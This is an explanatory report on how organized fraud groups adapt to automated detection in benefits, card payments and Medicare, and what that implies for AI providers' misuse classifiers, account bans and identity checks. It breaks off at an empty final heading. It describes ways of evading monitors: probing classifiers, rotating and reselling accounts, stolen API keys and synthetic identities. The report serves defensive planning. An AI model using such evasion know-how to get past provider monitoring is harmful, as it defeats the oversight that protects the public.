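# How organized adversaries adapt to automated detection, and what that means for AI misuse monitoring

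## Background: automated detection and the groups that try to defeat it

Automated detection uses software to score or flag applications, payments, insurance claims or user accounts without a person looking at each one. Benefit agencies, card issuers and insurers have used it against fraud for decades. Companies that offer AI models now run similar software on user requests to find people who want help with cyberattacks, scams, weapons or other prohibited work. In both fields, the hardest opponents are organized adversaries, meaning two or more people who divide the work of abusing a system and keep going after individual attempts fail. Such a group can learn from a refusal and try something else. Fraud investigators have watched groups do this for much longer than AI companies have, so the fraud record is a reasonable place to look for what an AI monitoring team should expect.

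### How a detector works

A detector starts from signals, which are facts about an item that software can collect cheaply. For an unemployment claim these might include the internet address the claim came from, the bank account due to receive the money, and whether the Social Security number belongs to someone who has died. The detector turns the signals into a score. At its simplest the score is a yes or no from a fixed rule, such as rejecting anyone whose stated income is over the program's limit. Data matching compares the application with an outside database. Predictive models weigh many signals at once, with weights learned from past cases, and network analysis looks for links between items, for instance several hundred applicants at one address. All of these are in use in US public programs, according to GAO's *Fraud Risk in Federal Programs* (2025). (GAO is the Government Accountability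 Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.)

The operator then picks a threshold, the score above which the detector blocks an item or sends it for review. Operators can also ask the user about a flagged item. Unemployment officials in one state told GAO that they flag changes to a claimant's bank details, which can be a sign of a stolen password, and ask the claimant whether they intended the change.

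A detector can flag a legitimate user or transaction (a false positive) or miss a bad one (a false negative). Moving the detection threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In unemployment insurance, a false positive means that someone out of work waits longer for money, while a false negative means that money is lost to fraud. State managers told GAO that it is hard to meet federal payment deadlines while also verifying identities.

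The same trade-off appears in AI monitoring. For *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a misuse classifier, a model that checks requests to an AI system, or the system's answers, for signs of harm. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of a sample of benign traces (records of an AI agent's work on a task), the classifier caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in their test, while a general-purpose language model reading the text caught 72.7%.

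Those rates are good, but when harmful use is rare, most flags can still fall on legitimate users. Suppose that one session in 1,000 is harmful and that both rates hold for whole sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions, the classifier would flag 93 of the 100 harmful ones and up to 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. At that maximum, about 98% of flags would fall on legitimate users. This is the main reason a flag usually leads to a second check rather than an immediate ban.

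The calculation also depends on future harmful sessions resembling the ones in the test, but organized adversaries change their behavior to avoid detection. The resulting change in the detector's incoming data is called adversarial drift. Software that spots faulty parts on an assembly line doesn't have this problem, because the parts don't change in response to inspection. Federal and state officials told GAO that they were continuously "one step" behind organized groups.

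### Three settings for fraud

When COVID-19 closed businesses in 2020, the US government paid extra unemployment benefits through the states and lent money to firms through the Paycheck Protection Program and the COVID-19 Economic Injury Disaster Loan program. Some programs let applicants certify their own eligibility, and applications that people had once made in person moved online. By October 2020 the Small Business Administration had paid out more than three times as much in disaster loans as in all previous years since its creation in 1953. GAO describes groups using bots to file large numbers of applications within minutes, often with the same documents, which leaves staff who review applications by hand less time for each one. Organized groups took an unknown share of the estimated $300 billion lost in the largest programs. In November 2020, one state ran a one-time match of its unemployment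 rolls against tax records and found 380,000 recipients without a recent return. Some may have been honest claimants who had filed no return, so the figure is not a count of fraud, but it gives an idea of how many claims a simple check could have sent for review.

Card payments leave far less time. When a customer pays, the merchant's bank sends the request through the card network to the issuer, the bank that gave out the card, and the issuer's software must approve or decline it almost at once. The software typically uses the amount, the merchant, the location and the cardholder's past spending. The buyer learns the decision immediately, but the issuer may not learn that it approved a fraud until the cardholder disputes the charge weeks later. Criminals can easily divide the work, with some stealing card data, others selling it, and others turning it into goods or cash. They also target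 government benefit cards. GAO describes a group accused of taking more than $181 million from recipients of two US aid programs between June 2022 and February 2024, using skimmers, devices that copy a card's details when its owner uses it.

Insurers usually have days or weeks before they pay, but they depend on documents that other people write. In motor insurance, rings stage or invent collisions, add passengers who claim injuries, and bring in clinics, lawyers or repair shops to produce the paperwork. Each claim can look ordinary by itself, but repeated names and phone numbers across seemingly unrelated claims expose the ring. In health insurance, the fraud often comes from the care provider. Between January 2018 and May 2021, a hospice owner and a conspirator took over $9 million from Medicare, the US program for older and disabled people, by filing false claims and paying kickbacks.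 Their group also targeted three pandemic relief programs. State officials told GAO of patients who underwent unnecessary tests so that fraudsters could bill Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes.

### Who the groups are

GAO sorts groups that defraud public programs into three types, though a group can have features of more than one. The groups range in size from two people to hundreds.

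Organized criminal enterprises are established, generally large syndicates that often run criminal businesses besides fraud. They divide the work among specialist cells. One obtains stolen identities, another prepares and files the false documents, and another moves and launders the proceeds. Black Axe, which originated in Nigeria, has international, national and local leadership, and members of its local zones serve as treasurer, secretary and security officer. These enterprises mostly attack a program from outside and from several jurisdictions at once.

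Groups that defraud a program form among people already connected to it, who may be beneficiaries, administrators or contractors. They can also include outside helpers, such as tax preparers and attorneys who supply false paperwork. One such group set up dozens of shell companies to enroll in the program and launder the money. Identity checks probably do little to stop the insiders, because many of them use their real identities.

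Opportunistically organized groups are smaller and simpler. Typically, one person learns of a scheme and recruits friends or relatives to take part for a kickback. Some of these groups form in online communities.

GAO's data on pandemic fraud suggest that a large share of fraud is organized in this sense, but they don't support a more precise estimate. Using Justice Department statements and court records from March 2020 to December 2024, GAO found 1,875 people convicted of pandemic-fraud offenses with final charges on record. Of these, 46%, or roughly 860 people, had faced a conspiracy charge. GAO's summary page says that groups made up almost half of those convicted, but the full report treats the charge only as an indicator of group activity, and it includes people who were charged with conspiracy but convicted of something else. The figure also counts defendants rather than schemes, so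 a ring of ten counts ten times. On the other hand, it may understate organized fraud because it leaves out everyone whom prosecutors never reached, and groups working from abroad are presumably over-represented among those people.

Officials told GAO that groups and individuals generally leave the same indicators of fraud. A group can stand out by its scale (thousands of applications in a short time), by connections (the same personal details behind many applications) and by outliers, such as Medicaid claims for trips that make no sense given the distance or the hour. Software that scores each application separately, without keeping a record of earlier ones, cannot detect scale or connections. Scale is also becoming a weaker clue, since the officials expect bots and AI to let a single fraudster work at roughly the volume of a group.

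### How AI providers monitor for misuse

AI providers face a similar problem. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) classifies monitors by the information they receive, whether they carry information over from earlier steps, and whether they judge the content of a conversation or the actions an AI agent takes. Providers combine several kinds in layers and also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. By May 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was listing real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and threat intelligence among its safeguards. Most public knowledge of these layers comes from the providers' own documents, which are good evidence of what exists but only weakly support conclusions about how well it works.

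Classifiers act during a conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of them, built from Claude models, each watching for one kind of harm. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, for example, the system can add instructions that steer the model's reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply. These classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (word fragments), so their design has to take computing needs into account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that picks out messages about biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Only those go on to a slower reasoning model, which assigns the response to a category in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's activations, the numbers inside the network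 as it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text before it reaches the user until a separate check clears or blocks it. Anthropic acknowledges in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defenses.

AI providers can review stored conversations to catch misuse that no single exchange reveals. Anthropic uses a method it calls hierarchical summarization, in which software summarizes individual interactions and then checks the summaries for signs of misuse across an account. Anthropic gives automated influence operations as an example of misuse that may only look like a violation in aggregate. This review is the AI counterpart of looking for scale and connections. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) argues that the most sophisticated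 misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction and discarding it at once is not enough. The company therefore keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days by default, under the policy in Anthropic's *Covered Models*. *Beyond Training* (2026) records that OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default on its API, the interface through which developers connect their own software.

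However, monitoring does not cover all traffic, and the gaps often depend on the customer's contract. According to its abuse monitoring documentation, Google Cloud logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days for the advanced Anthropic and OpenAI models it hosts. For most of Google's own models, it logs prompts only after a classifier has found something suspicious, and customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. Anthropic has temporarily let some business customers use its strongest generally available models with no data retention while it builds a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. Real-time classifiers still check this traffic, but until the system is ready there are no stored conversations to review.

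Account enforcement means judging a user rather than a single message. OpenAI can send an account that crosses set risk thresholds to deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer. It may then monitor the account more closely, apply a stricter blocking setting, invite the user to apply for a vetted-access program, remove some capabilities, or ban the account. Businesses that serve many end users through the API can attach an identifier to each one, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business. OpenAI still calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain", because security researchers and attackers ask for many of the same things. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) adds that a ban may extend to the user's other accounts and that the company takes steps to detect new ones.

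Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* counts 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, with 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 succeeded. The success rate of roughly one appeal in ten doesn't measure how often bans are mistaken, because only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal. Someone running disposable accounts has little reason to appeal, and an honest user may move to another service instead.

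Human reviewers and investigators handle what automation can't settle. Some of this work is routine, such as when reviewers at Microsoft confirm or correct the classification of flagged content. Other teams investigate whole operations. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how its investigators find suspicious activity, work out what the actor was doing and how, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts involved, and use what they learned to update the classifiers. Some of their leads come from intelligence partners and public sources. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The actors ranged from suspected state-sponsored groups to commercial spyware vendors and ordinary criminals. The company chose the most notable and novel cases it had seen, so they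 are a poor guide to typical misuse, but they do support its statement that persistent actors continuously test its safeguards and try to get around them.

### Four ways of adapting

Organized adversaries adapt to detection in four main ways. They probe a detector with small trial attempts to learn what it lets through. They hide who is really applying, paying or asking by using a real person's identity or a synthetic identity, which combines real and invented details. They use account rotation, spreading activity over many accounts and replacing the ones that get banned. They also move blocked activity to another target, method, place or time, which is called displacement.

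## Estimate what it costs an adversary to get past detection

Every way of adapting to detection takes a group money or effort. Probing uses up accounts, synthetic identities cost money, and a group that moves to a new target has to learn how that target works. A monitoring team can therefore aim to make evasion more expensive. Against a group that is after money, the team can succeed by making abuse cost more than it earns, even if abuse remains possible.

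### Profit per account

A simple model has three terms. Let v be the value of one useful request to the adversary, n the number of useful requests an account makes before the provider bans it, and c the price of the account, including whatever the adversary pays to pass the sign-up checks. Then:

profit per account = v × n − c

The adversary breaks even when n, the number of useful requests an account makes, equals the cost of the account, c, divided by the value of each useful request, v. If an account costs $1 and each useful request is worth 2 cents, the account has to last for 50 useful requests.

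Most defensive measures mainly affect one term. Sign-up checks raise c. Account-level monitoring, which judges an account by its whole history, payment details and connections, lowers n by getting the account banned sooner. Linking accounts lowers n for every account in a network at once. A misuse classifier that blocks a reply also lowers n, because only useful requests count towards it. Vaguer answers lower v. An adversary who disguises a question to look harmless may also lower v by getting a less useful answer.

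If each new account comes with free trial credits that the adversary can resell, the sale may recover the account's cost on the first day, and c is in effect negative.

The model leaves out fixed costs, such as writing the software that runs the accounts. A large operation spreads these over thousands of accounts, which is one reason organized groups can afford more evasion than individuals. If a change to the detector breaks the software, the group has to pay part of the fixed cost again. The model also leaves out the risk of prosecution and the profit available elsewhere. A group may abandon a provider where it still makes money because another is easier to exploit.

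### The game between classifier and adversary

Besides the price of an account, the cost of evasion depends on how far the adversary disguises what the account does. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this decision for spam filters as a game between a classifier and an adversary, whereas standard machine learning assumes that filtering doesn't change the data. The classifier labels items as malicious or innocent, and both its mistakes and the features it measures count against it. The adversary can change the features of malicious items, such as the words in a spam email, but every change has a cost. Part of that cost is lost effectiveness, since a spammer gains nothing from an email so altered that it no longer sells the product.

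Their classifier is naive Bayes, a simple method that gives each feature a score for how strongly it points to malice and adds the scores up. It flags an item when the total exceeds a threshold. The adversary looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total back down to the threshold, and makes them only if:

cost of the cheapest disguise < gain from getting through

Suppose a spam email scores 3 points over the threshold and the spammer has three possible edits. The first lowers the score by 2 points and costs 10 cents. The other two lower it by 1.5 points each and cost 4 cents and 5 cents. The cheapest way to lower the score by 3 points is to make the second and third edits, for 9 cents. The spammer makes them if getting the email through would earn 10 cents, but not if it would earn 8 cents.

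A stricter threshold makes disguise harder, because the adversary has more points to remove, but it also produces more false positives. A feature that separated good from bad very well in past data may be of little use if adversaries can easily change it. The wording of a request to an AI model is probably easy to change. An account's payment history, or a record of which computers an AI agent actually tried to break into, should be harder to fake.

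In the spam experiments, a classifier designed to account for disguise greatly outperformed a standard one. But Dalvi and colleagues mainly studied a game in which each side moves only once, while in practice both sides keep adapting. They proved that a stable outcome always exists in one restricted version, where every change either costs one unit or is impossible. Finding that outcome requires knowing how likely every possible item is, and neither side knows this in practice.

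They also assumed that the adversary knows the classifier completely. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), called that unrealistic and asked how an adversary could learn enough about a classifier to attack it. For linear classifiers, which use simple weighted sums and include naive Bayes, they found efficient ways to do this and demonstrated them on real spam data. Keeping a simple detector's rules secret may therefore delay an adversary less than the operator hopes. On a live service, though, every probe puts an account at risk, so learning about the classifier adds to the adversary's costs, on top of the cost of disguise.

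### Attacks that don't pay

Most internet users seem to get through the year unharmed, even though many attacks are technically possible. Florêncio and Herley (2011) argued in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that many of these attacks never happen because they lose money. Someone who attacks millions of people at once cares about the average return on the effort, whereas security analysis often assumes that a user is only as safe as their weakest habit. Knowing the name of a person's dog might occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

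As a made-up example, suppose that finding out one dog's name costs $1 of labor, and that one name in 10,000 opens an account holding $2,000. An attacker who collected a million names would spend $1 million, get into 100 accounts, and take $200,000, for a loss of $800,000.

A researcher who gets one harmful answer past an AI misuse classifier has shown that evasion is possible, but not that anyone will do it in bulk. The monitoring team also needs to know how much work the evasion takes, how often it succeeds and what the answer is worth.

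There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this argument. The first is that it depends on the price of labor, which AI can lower. If software could find a dog's name for 10 cents, the same million names would cost $100,000 and the attack would make a profit of $100,000. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) quotes John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, warning of "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks" run on stolen AI access. Attacks that never appeared in the fraud record because they were unprofitable may become profitable.

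The other reason is that some adversaries don't need a profit. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) limits the argument to financially motivated crime against the general public, where attackers' gains are finite and their techniques must work at scale. Herley accepts that protecting against every attack can be appropriate in high-assurance settings. An AI provider has both kinds of problem. Cost reasoning fits spam, scams and resold access fairly well, but not a state agency or someone seeking help with a biological weapon, for whom one good answer could justify almost any account price.

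### What a fake account costs

The best public data on account prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*). Most large platforms ask new users to enter a code texted to a working phone number. Vendors sell these verifications on demand, using banks of thousands of SIM cards. The index tracks the daily price of a verification for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

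The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that, over the year to July 2025, the average verification cost $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia, compared with $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The university attributes the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. The researchers identified 17 vendors and kept the ten with the most traffic. Their price index uses four of these at a time, with the rest in reserve, and also records how many verifications each vendor has in stock.

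The university's announcement mentions social media, dating, gaming, payment, streaming and shopping platforms, among others, but no AI providers, though the full list may include some. The averages cover all kinds of platform, so they are at best a rough guide to the cost of an AI account.

A working account can also cost more than the listed price. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. They attributed much of the difference to the use of virtual phone numbers, which many platforms now block, instead of physical SIM cards. If buyers pay for failures, a 21% success rate makes each working account cost almost five times the listed price. Buyers also have to pay for email addresses, internet connections and, for paid plans, a means of payment.

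Even so, the prices are low enough to matter for planning. Phone verification for 20,000 accounts, about the size of a real network described later under linking accounts, would cost about $5,200 at the average US price and $98,600 at the average Japanese price. The operator will normally buy wherever it's cheapest, so the higher price applies only if the provider makes the phone number's country matter. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts, which are tied to visible phone numbers, averaged $1.02 and $0.89, compared with $0.10 for Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily be used in another.

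Now suppose that the provider adds an identity check, and that to pass it an adversary has to spend $50 per account on documents or a borrowed identity, which honest users would not have to pay. With US phone numbers, the 20,000 accounts would now cost just over $1 million. Whether that stops anyone depends on what the accounts earn. Both the $50 and the earnings in this table are hypothetical. The distiller covertly collects a model's answers in bulk to train another model without permission, which is called illicit distillation.

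| Adversary | Earnings per account | Profit at US phone price ($0.26) | Profit at Japanese phone price ($4.93) | Profit with US phone price and $50 check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spammer: 200 requests worth 1 cent each | $2 | $1.74 | −$2.93 | −$48.26 |
| Distiller: 2,000 requests worth 5 cents each | $100 | $99.74 | $95.07 | $49.74 |
| Extortion group: 3 requests worth $500 each | $1,500 | $1,499.74 | $1,495.07 | $1,449.74 |

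The Japanese phone price is already enough to stop the spammer. The $50 check only halves the distiller's profit, and it would barely affect the extortion group. Only better blocking or a ban after very few requests would stop that group.

The distiller's case shows how sign-up checks and bans support each other. If accounts cost 26 cents each, the provider would have to ban each one within five requests to make distillation unprofitable. With the sign-up check in place, a ban after 1,000 requests would be enough. An investigation that needs several days of evidence is therefore far more useful when replacement accounts are expensive.

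It's unclear whether a real check would cost adversaries as much as $50 per account. Kasada (2026), a company that sells bot protection, describes one seller who offers a made-up Canadian identity for around $200, with a supposedly unused Social Insurance Number and a credit card application already filed. If the buyer can use it for four AI accounts before someone notices, that comes to $50 each. But Kasada also counted 13.2 million sales of accounts labeled as verified or protected by a second login step in the first quarter of 2026, for a total of $24.6 million, or about $1.86 per account. The labels cover everything from a confirmed phone to a full identity check, so the average is a poor measure of what it costs to pass a strict check. Still, it suggests that providers shouldn't assume adversaries must spend a lot to pass a check that is expensive to run.

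### The trade in AI accounts

Many adversaries buy access that someone else has already obtained instead of signing up themselves. Some use a proxy reseller, a service that sells access to an AI model through accounts it controls, which hides the real user's identity. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes groups that pool accounts across several AI providers, share the cost, abuse free trials and replace accounts automatically. At least two groups linked to China had used or tried tools of this kind.

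*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports an investigation by Okta, a company that sells login software. Okta found people reselling AI access, sometimes at 70% to 90% off standard prices. The sellers had two main sources.

One source is fake sign-ups that collect promotional credits. A seller that relied on $100 cloud credits accidentally exposed data showing nearly 900 active users. At an AI video company that offered free trials, Okta logged more than 105,000 sign-up attempts in a month from 251 internet addresses. Reselling $100 of credit at 70% to 90% off brings in $10 to $30, which is a large return on a 26-cent phone verification but would not cover a $50 identity check. A cheaper remedy might be to hold back the credit until the account has some history.

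The other source is theft. Criminals use malware to steal session tokens, which keep a user logged in, and API keys, which let software use a paid account. Okta examined one batch of stolen data that appeared on Telegram in August 2026. It held logs from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, including thousands of unexpired session tokens for large technology and AI companies and dozens of working API keys. The provider's sign-up checks don't stop this kind of access because the account's real owner already passed them.

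Theft also changes who pays for the requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Google's incident response company Mandiant, describes intruders who ran AI models at a victim's expense. Tredger's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (2026) reports that one reseller offered unlimited access for around $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate plan. The actor behind it passed nearly $1 million in costs to a victim organization. Covering that bill would take over 16,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 each, which supports Google's belief that the service needs stolen keys to make a profit. Spending caps on keys, which both Google and Okta recommend, limit n for a stolen account even when nobody has noticed the theft.

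Some sellers guarantee their accounts against bans. *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, relays a *Financial Times* interview in which Hultquist described discounts of up to 97% and sellers who replace banned accounts for free. At 97% off, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. A buyer with such a guarantee loses little more than time when the provider bans the account. The ban still costs the seller something, but the seller can spread that cost over all its customers. A provider that wants bans to be costly therefore has to shorten the average life of the seller's accounts as a whole.

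### Does a rising price mean better defense?

*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) summarizes the September 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, which covers the account market. According to the summary, underground demand for logins to Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools had risen sharply, and average marketplace prices had more than doubled during the year. An AI provider might like to read the higher prices as evidence that its defenses work, since c has gone up.

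A higher price alone doesn't show whether defenses have improved or demand has grown. Better defense makes accounts scarcer, which should raise the price and reduce sales, while higher demand raises both. Kasada found that sales of paid AI accounts on the criminal marketplaces it monitors rose from an average of six a day to 3,845 a day in the first quarter of 2026, while supply stayed roughly flat. The exact multiple deserves little weight, because the starting figure is tiny and a change in one marketplace could account for much of the growth. Kasada also sells defenses against this trade. Still, together with Google's description of the market, its data make higher demand the more likely main cause.

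The price of phone verifications can rise even when a platform's defenses haven't improved. The Cambridge team found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts. The team thinks this happened because influence operations were buying more accounts. It found no such link for platforms like Facebook, where a foreign account works just as well.

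An average price can also rise because sellers switch to better products, such as premium subscriptions instead of basic ones, or accounts that last a month instead of a day. Buyers then pay more per account, but not necessarily more per useful request. The discounts that Okta and Google reported in September suggest that, even after the increase, plenty of resold access was still much cheaper than a legitimate subscription.

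A higher price, whatever its cause, discourages low-value misuse such as spam, but thieves also earn more for each account they steal, which gives them a reason to steal more. To check whether a particular defense worked, a provider could compare sales of its own accounts with sales of a competitor's before and after the change. If its accounts became more expensive relative to the competitor's, fewer of them sold, and sellers stopped offering free replacements, the defense would be a plausible explanation.

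## Check who is opening an account

The $50 identity check in the last section's table was hypothetical. Some of the best evidence on real checks comes from US unemployment insurance in 2020 and 2021, when states introduced them at different times during a wave of organized fraud. Records from those systems show what happened to applications just before and after a check began.

### Nine months of self-certification

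Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) in March 2020 for people not covered by ordinary unemployment insurance, such as the self-employed. For an ordinary claim, the state can ask the former employer whether the person worked there and why they left, but a self-employed applicant has no employer to ask. For the first nine months, PUA applicants certified their own work history and eligibility, and the state paid on that basis. In December 2020 Congress required applicants to provide documents showing earlier work and states to have procedures for verifying identity. The program expired in September 2021.

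Federal News Network reported a Labor Department estimate that nearly 36% of PUA spending was improper. That figure includes honest mistakes as well as fraud.

GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* (July 2024) traces how the states added controls. In spring 2023, GAO surveyed the unemployment agencies of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, and 48 of the 51 replied. Nine of those 48 (18.8%) were using an outside company to verify identities in April 2020. The share was still only 29.2% in June, but it eventually peaked at 79.2% (38 agencies). The share using data analytics to look for unusual claims rose from 43.8% to 91.7%. The agencies were describing events from two or three years earlier, and GAO did not verify their answers. GAO also did not establish whether each control covered every claim, so the peak figures may overstate how much protection the states had.

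A new control does less good if a state doesn't apply it to continuing claims, according to GAO. One state began verifying identities in August 2020 but didn't go back to claims it had already approved. A claim from July therefore escaped the check, and the state paid more than $13,000 on it over 65 weeks. The warning signs were an unusually high number of claims from the same single-family address, a Social Security number with no connection to the state, and the person's steady income somewhere else.

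A check can also come too late for a new claim. In another case, a state rejected an applicant about a month after they applied because they hadn't completed identity verification. But PUA allowed states to backdate claims to the start of a person's unemployment, and by then the applicant had received over $9,000.

An AI provider that introduces an identity check faces the same two problems. If the check applies only to new accounts, an organized adversary can keep using old ones, which become more valuable to resellers. If new users get full access while the check is pending, an adversary may finish its work before it fails the check. The provider can check old accounts too, starting with those that share details with known abusive accounts, and keep usage limits low for new users until they pass.

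### Claims before and after the checks

New claims fell sharply in almost every state that tightened controls. The Arizona figures below come from the Arizona Department of Economic Security's *DES Expands ID.me Identity Verification for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance Claimants* (2020). ID.me is a company that verifies identities online. Axios (2021) collected the other figures from official state data.

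| State | Weekly new claims before | Weekly new claims after | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arizona, October to November 2020 | 570,400 | 6,700 | 98.8% |
| California, September to October 2020 | 440,882 | 14,843 | 96.6% |
| New York, March 2021 | 43,863 (four-week average) | 3,421 | 92.2% |
| Florida, January to February 2021 | 111,904 | 10,480 | 90.6% |

Other changes may have contributed to California's drop. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, the state had also stopped automatically approving backdated claims, which made each fraudulent claim worth less. The low week also fell within a two-week reset of the claims system. The Arizona and Florida figures are each based on one very high week and one low one, which exaggerates the typical change. Still, drops this large are hard to explain without a lot of fraud, because genuine unemployment doesn't fall by 90%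 in a few weeks.

The drops did not always last. Arizona changed its application process in the summer of 2020 to prevent fraud, and the Washington Examiner's *Unemployment claims plummet after Arizona retools process to deter fraud* (2020) reported that new claims fell from 266,674 to 52,293 in a week. Ten weeks later they reached the record of 570,400, which the state attributed largely to suspected fraud. An evaluation in August would have judged the change a success. Axios also warned that when fraud falls in one state or program, it is just as likely to have moved to another.

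The amount of money paid out is a better measure than the number of applications. Khetan, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Unemployment Insurance Fraud in the Debit Card Market*, studied 35 million debit card transactions. They used software to sort the cards into five groups by how much unemployment money each card received, how much of it the holder withdrew as cash and how quickly, and whether the card also received wages. Cards in two groups looked suspicious in ways that fit identity theft. Thirty states adopted outside identity checks at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in payouts in states that had just adopted checks with the change in states that hadn't. They found that the checks reduced payouts to suspicious cards by 27% and the number of suspicious cards receiving benefits by 20%. Payouts to other cards did not fall significantly.

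A 27% fall is much smaller than 90%, probably in part because the states would never have paid some of the bulk applications anyway. Old claims that nobody rechecked and fraudsters who passed the check would also have kept payouts up. But the 27% figure has a weakness, because the researchers identified suspicious cards by spending patterns rather than proven fraud. An honest claimant who lives on cash and withdraws the whole benefit at once might look like an identity thief. If the check shut that person out, the researchers would count the lost benefit as prevented fraud.

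For an AI provider, the main caveat is that much of the pandemic fraud had faced no controls. The claims data show that many people who filed in bulk could not immediately get past an identity check, but the data are weak evidence of how well a strong check would stop a group that has had months to find a way around it.

### What a stolen identity can get past

Groups mostly got around identity requirements by using other people's identities. GAO's 2025 report on organized fraud describes groups buying stolen and synthetic identities in bulk and looking for people whose details were less likely to trigger a control, including the homeless and the dead. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2022) reports that in Washington State alone, the auditor identified almost $643 million in claims submitted with stolen identities.

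A stolen identity will pass some checks but not others. Data matching should catch an invented Social Security number or a dead person's, but a living person's stolen number passes. A synthetic identity built around a real number may also pass if the state matches only the number, and fail if the state also matches the name and date of birth. Many of the outside companies that states hired used photos or video to confirm that the applicant was the person on the identity document. That check is much harder to pass for someone who has only bought personal details, but it does little to stop recruits who, like the program insiders described earlier, use their real identities.

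Even a correct identification may not be enough. In a February 2021 claim that GAO found, an outside service verified the applicant's identity, but the applicant's own documents showed work in a different state and lower earnings than the application stated. The state paid over $13,000 before it suspended the benefits that July, when the applicant failed to prove residency. In another case, a state accepted a wage statement that used several fonts and listed Social Security numbers that didn't match the applicant's.

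Instead of applying themselves, some criminals took over the benefits of people who had qualified honestly. Two states told GAO that additional identity checks had helped against this, and one said the surge had ended. We can't tell from GAO's cases how often a group beat a photo check, but they show that a program needs to verify people again at some point after it has let them in.

### Buying a company that has already passed

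Medicare lets a supplier of medical equipment submit claims only after it has enrolled. In June 2025 the Justice Department charged 11 people with belonging to a group, based in Russia and elsewhere, that had avoided this step by buying suppliers already able to bill. The IRS's *Eleven defendants indicted in multibillion health care fraud scheme* (2025) sets out the allegations. (The IRS is the US tax agency, which took part in the case.)

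According to the charges, the group bought dozens of suppliers and paid foreign nationals and others to pose as their owners. It created company records that hid who was in control. It then used the stolen identities of more than a million Americans to quickly bill Medicare for over $10.6 billion. When law enforcement shut down a supplier, the group bought another and recruited someone new to pose as its owner.

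In a related case, the Department of Justice's *New York Business Owner Sentenced to Prison for Using Shell Companies* describes how the group allegedly gave the false owners fake sale documents and company registrations for opening bank accounts. A New York man who laundered money for the group pleaded guilty in October 2025 and received a 37-month sentence in May 2026. The banks could have correctly verified the identity of the person opening an account without discovering that someone else ran the company.

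Medicare paid only about $41 million, or 0.4% of what the group billed, because officials stopped most of the claims before payment. Private insurers that supplement Medicare paid nearly $900 million. The group had been able to enroll, so Medicare's protection came from checks on the claims.

Checking someone only when they open an account doesn't show who holds it later. A Medicare rule that took effect in January 2026 partly addresses this problem. If a majority of a supplier's direct ownership changes hands within 36 months of its enrollment or its last such sale, the supplier loses its billing privileges and the new owner has to enroll and obtain accreditation, unless an exception applies (Hall Render, *36-Month Rule Applies to DMEPOS Suppliers Effective January 1, 2026*, 2026). The rule doesn't cover a supplier that has had the same owner for four years, and Katten's *The 36-Month Rule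 Comes to DMEPOS* notes that it doesn't cover changes in indirect ownership, such as the sale of a parent company. In February 2026 Medicare also stopped enrolling certain new medical supply companies nationwide, which may make suppliers that are already enrolled and outside the 36-month window more attractive to buy.

AI accounts change hands more easily than companies. The owner can sell an account on the market described earlier, rent it out through a proxy reseller, or have its key stolen. Anthropic investigated one account that turned out to be a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. Verifying whoever opened it would have revealed very little about those customers. An AI provider can't watch for a formal sale, as Medicare can, but it can repeat the identity check when payment details change, when the account is suddenly used from many places, or when its requests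 no longer resemble past ones. None of these changes proves that the account has a new owner, because a family may share an account or a company may hire a new engineer. A repeat check is therefore a better first response than a ban.

### Identity checks on AI users

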